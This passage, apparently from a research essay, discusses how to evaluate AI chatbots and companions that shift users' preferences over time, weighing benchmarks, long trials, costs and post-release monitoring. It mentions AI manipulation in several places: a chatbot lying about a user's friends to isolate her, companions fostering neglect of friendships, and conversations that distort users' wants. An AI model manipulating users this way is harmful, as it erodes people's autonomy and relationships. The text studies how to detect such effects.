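The most basic objection is that people disagree about which changes to preferences are bad, since a want can't be true or false. Even in simple ratings by 468 people of replies from HumanAgencyBench, the agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Evaluators could measure changes in people's preferences before judging whether those changes are acceptable. They could report how far preferences moved, how much of the shift lasted, and how many people had said beforehand that they didn't want it. Those results would be useful even without a verdict, but evaluators can defer judgment only while the class is used for reporting. If developers must delay a release because of a certain score, somebody has to decide how much change, and of what kind, is too much.

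A separate class might also **duplicate manipulation tests**. DarkBench already tests for attempts to foster friendship, HumanAgencyBench includes tests of values and relationships, and Google DeepMind's researchers count a changed preference as a changed belief. If a chatbot lies about Ana's friends and she loses interest in them, two classes might count the same conduct twice. However, these tests cover the chatbot's words or a person's attitude soon after a conversation, not lasting wants. Evaluators could avoid double counting by running one trial and reporting its effects on beliefs, wants and costs separately, but they wouldn't need a separate class to do that.

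Another risk is that **evaluators may impose their own values**. HumanAgencyBench deducts points if a chatbot agrees to be someone's companion, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would consider this unfair to a product made for companionship. Sharma and colleagues treat handing moral judgements to a chatbot as risky, but they also note that the high ratings for such conversations might reflect a robust human desire to defer. A devout person who has always followed a religious teacher might see nothing wrong with deferring.

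Using each participant's own meta-preferences as the standard reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the evaluators still choose the questions and the baseline. Refusing to measure preference shaping isn't neutral either, since a developer that tracks only time spent and ratings has already chosen a standard.

The last objection is ethical. Testing whether a companion makes people neglect their friends risks making them do so. Researchers would rightly exclude people in crisis, who may be the most affected. They could lower the risk by studying withdrawal among existing users, as Zhao and colleagues did, or by comparing a companion with a milder version of itself. They would also need stopping rules and help for participants who become isolated.

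Payments to participants in that experiment would have come to about $40,000 if everyone had completed every survey and kept to the rules. A six-month trial would cost several times as much, plus staff, which a large AI company could afford but a small one could not. The delay is a bigger obstacle than the cost, because a developer may have replaced the model before the trial ends. Kanwal and Tran suggest stricter requirements for systems that persist, adapt to a person and strongly influence them. On that principle, a companion app would need a long trial, but a chatbot that helps people fill in tax forms would not.

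### Three ways to organize the testing

Preference shaping could be its own class, one measure within manipulation testing, or something companies monitor after release. These options can be combined, but they suit different findings.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate class | Somebody has to test for slow changes and report them | Needs an agreed line if the results trigger safeguards | Unwanted shifts that persist once beliefs and costs are equal, and that manipulation scores don't predict |
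| Measure within manipulation testing | Uses the same trials and avoids double counting | Evaluators may drop the long follow-up | Manipulation scores that predict which systems shift people's wants |
| Monitoring after release | Covers real use, rare groups and long periods | Usually has no comparison group, and the harm may already have happened | Shifts that appear only after many months, in small groups or after product updates |

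Anthropic's study shows that monitoring can detect trends but may not explain them. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings. They also analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't track how one person's wants changed from month to month.

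A company could do better by asking volunteers the same questions every few months and giving a new feature, such as memory, to a random half of them first, with the other half as a comparison group. This would make monitoring a kind of trial, so it would need the participants' consent.

For now, the evidence best supports adding a measure of preferences to manipulation testing, with long trials for AI companions and monitoring after release. The case for a separate class depends on a trial that measures values separately from beliefs before people use a system, after they have used it, and again after they stop. None of these studies did this. If such a trial found that people's preferences had shifted in a direction they had rejected in advance, and that the shift lasted once they knew the truth and could leave freely, that would be a serious harm the existing categories don't cover. A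 separate class would add little if the shifts disappeared once researchers corrected false beliefs and removed the barriers to leaving.
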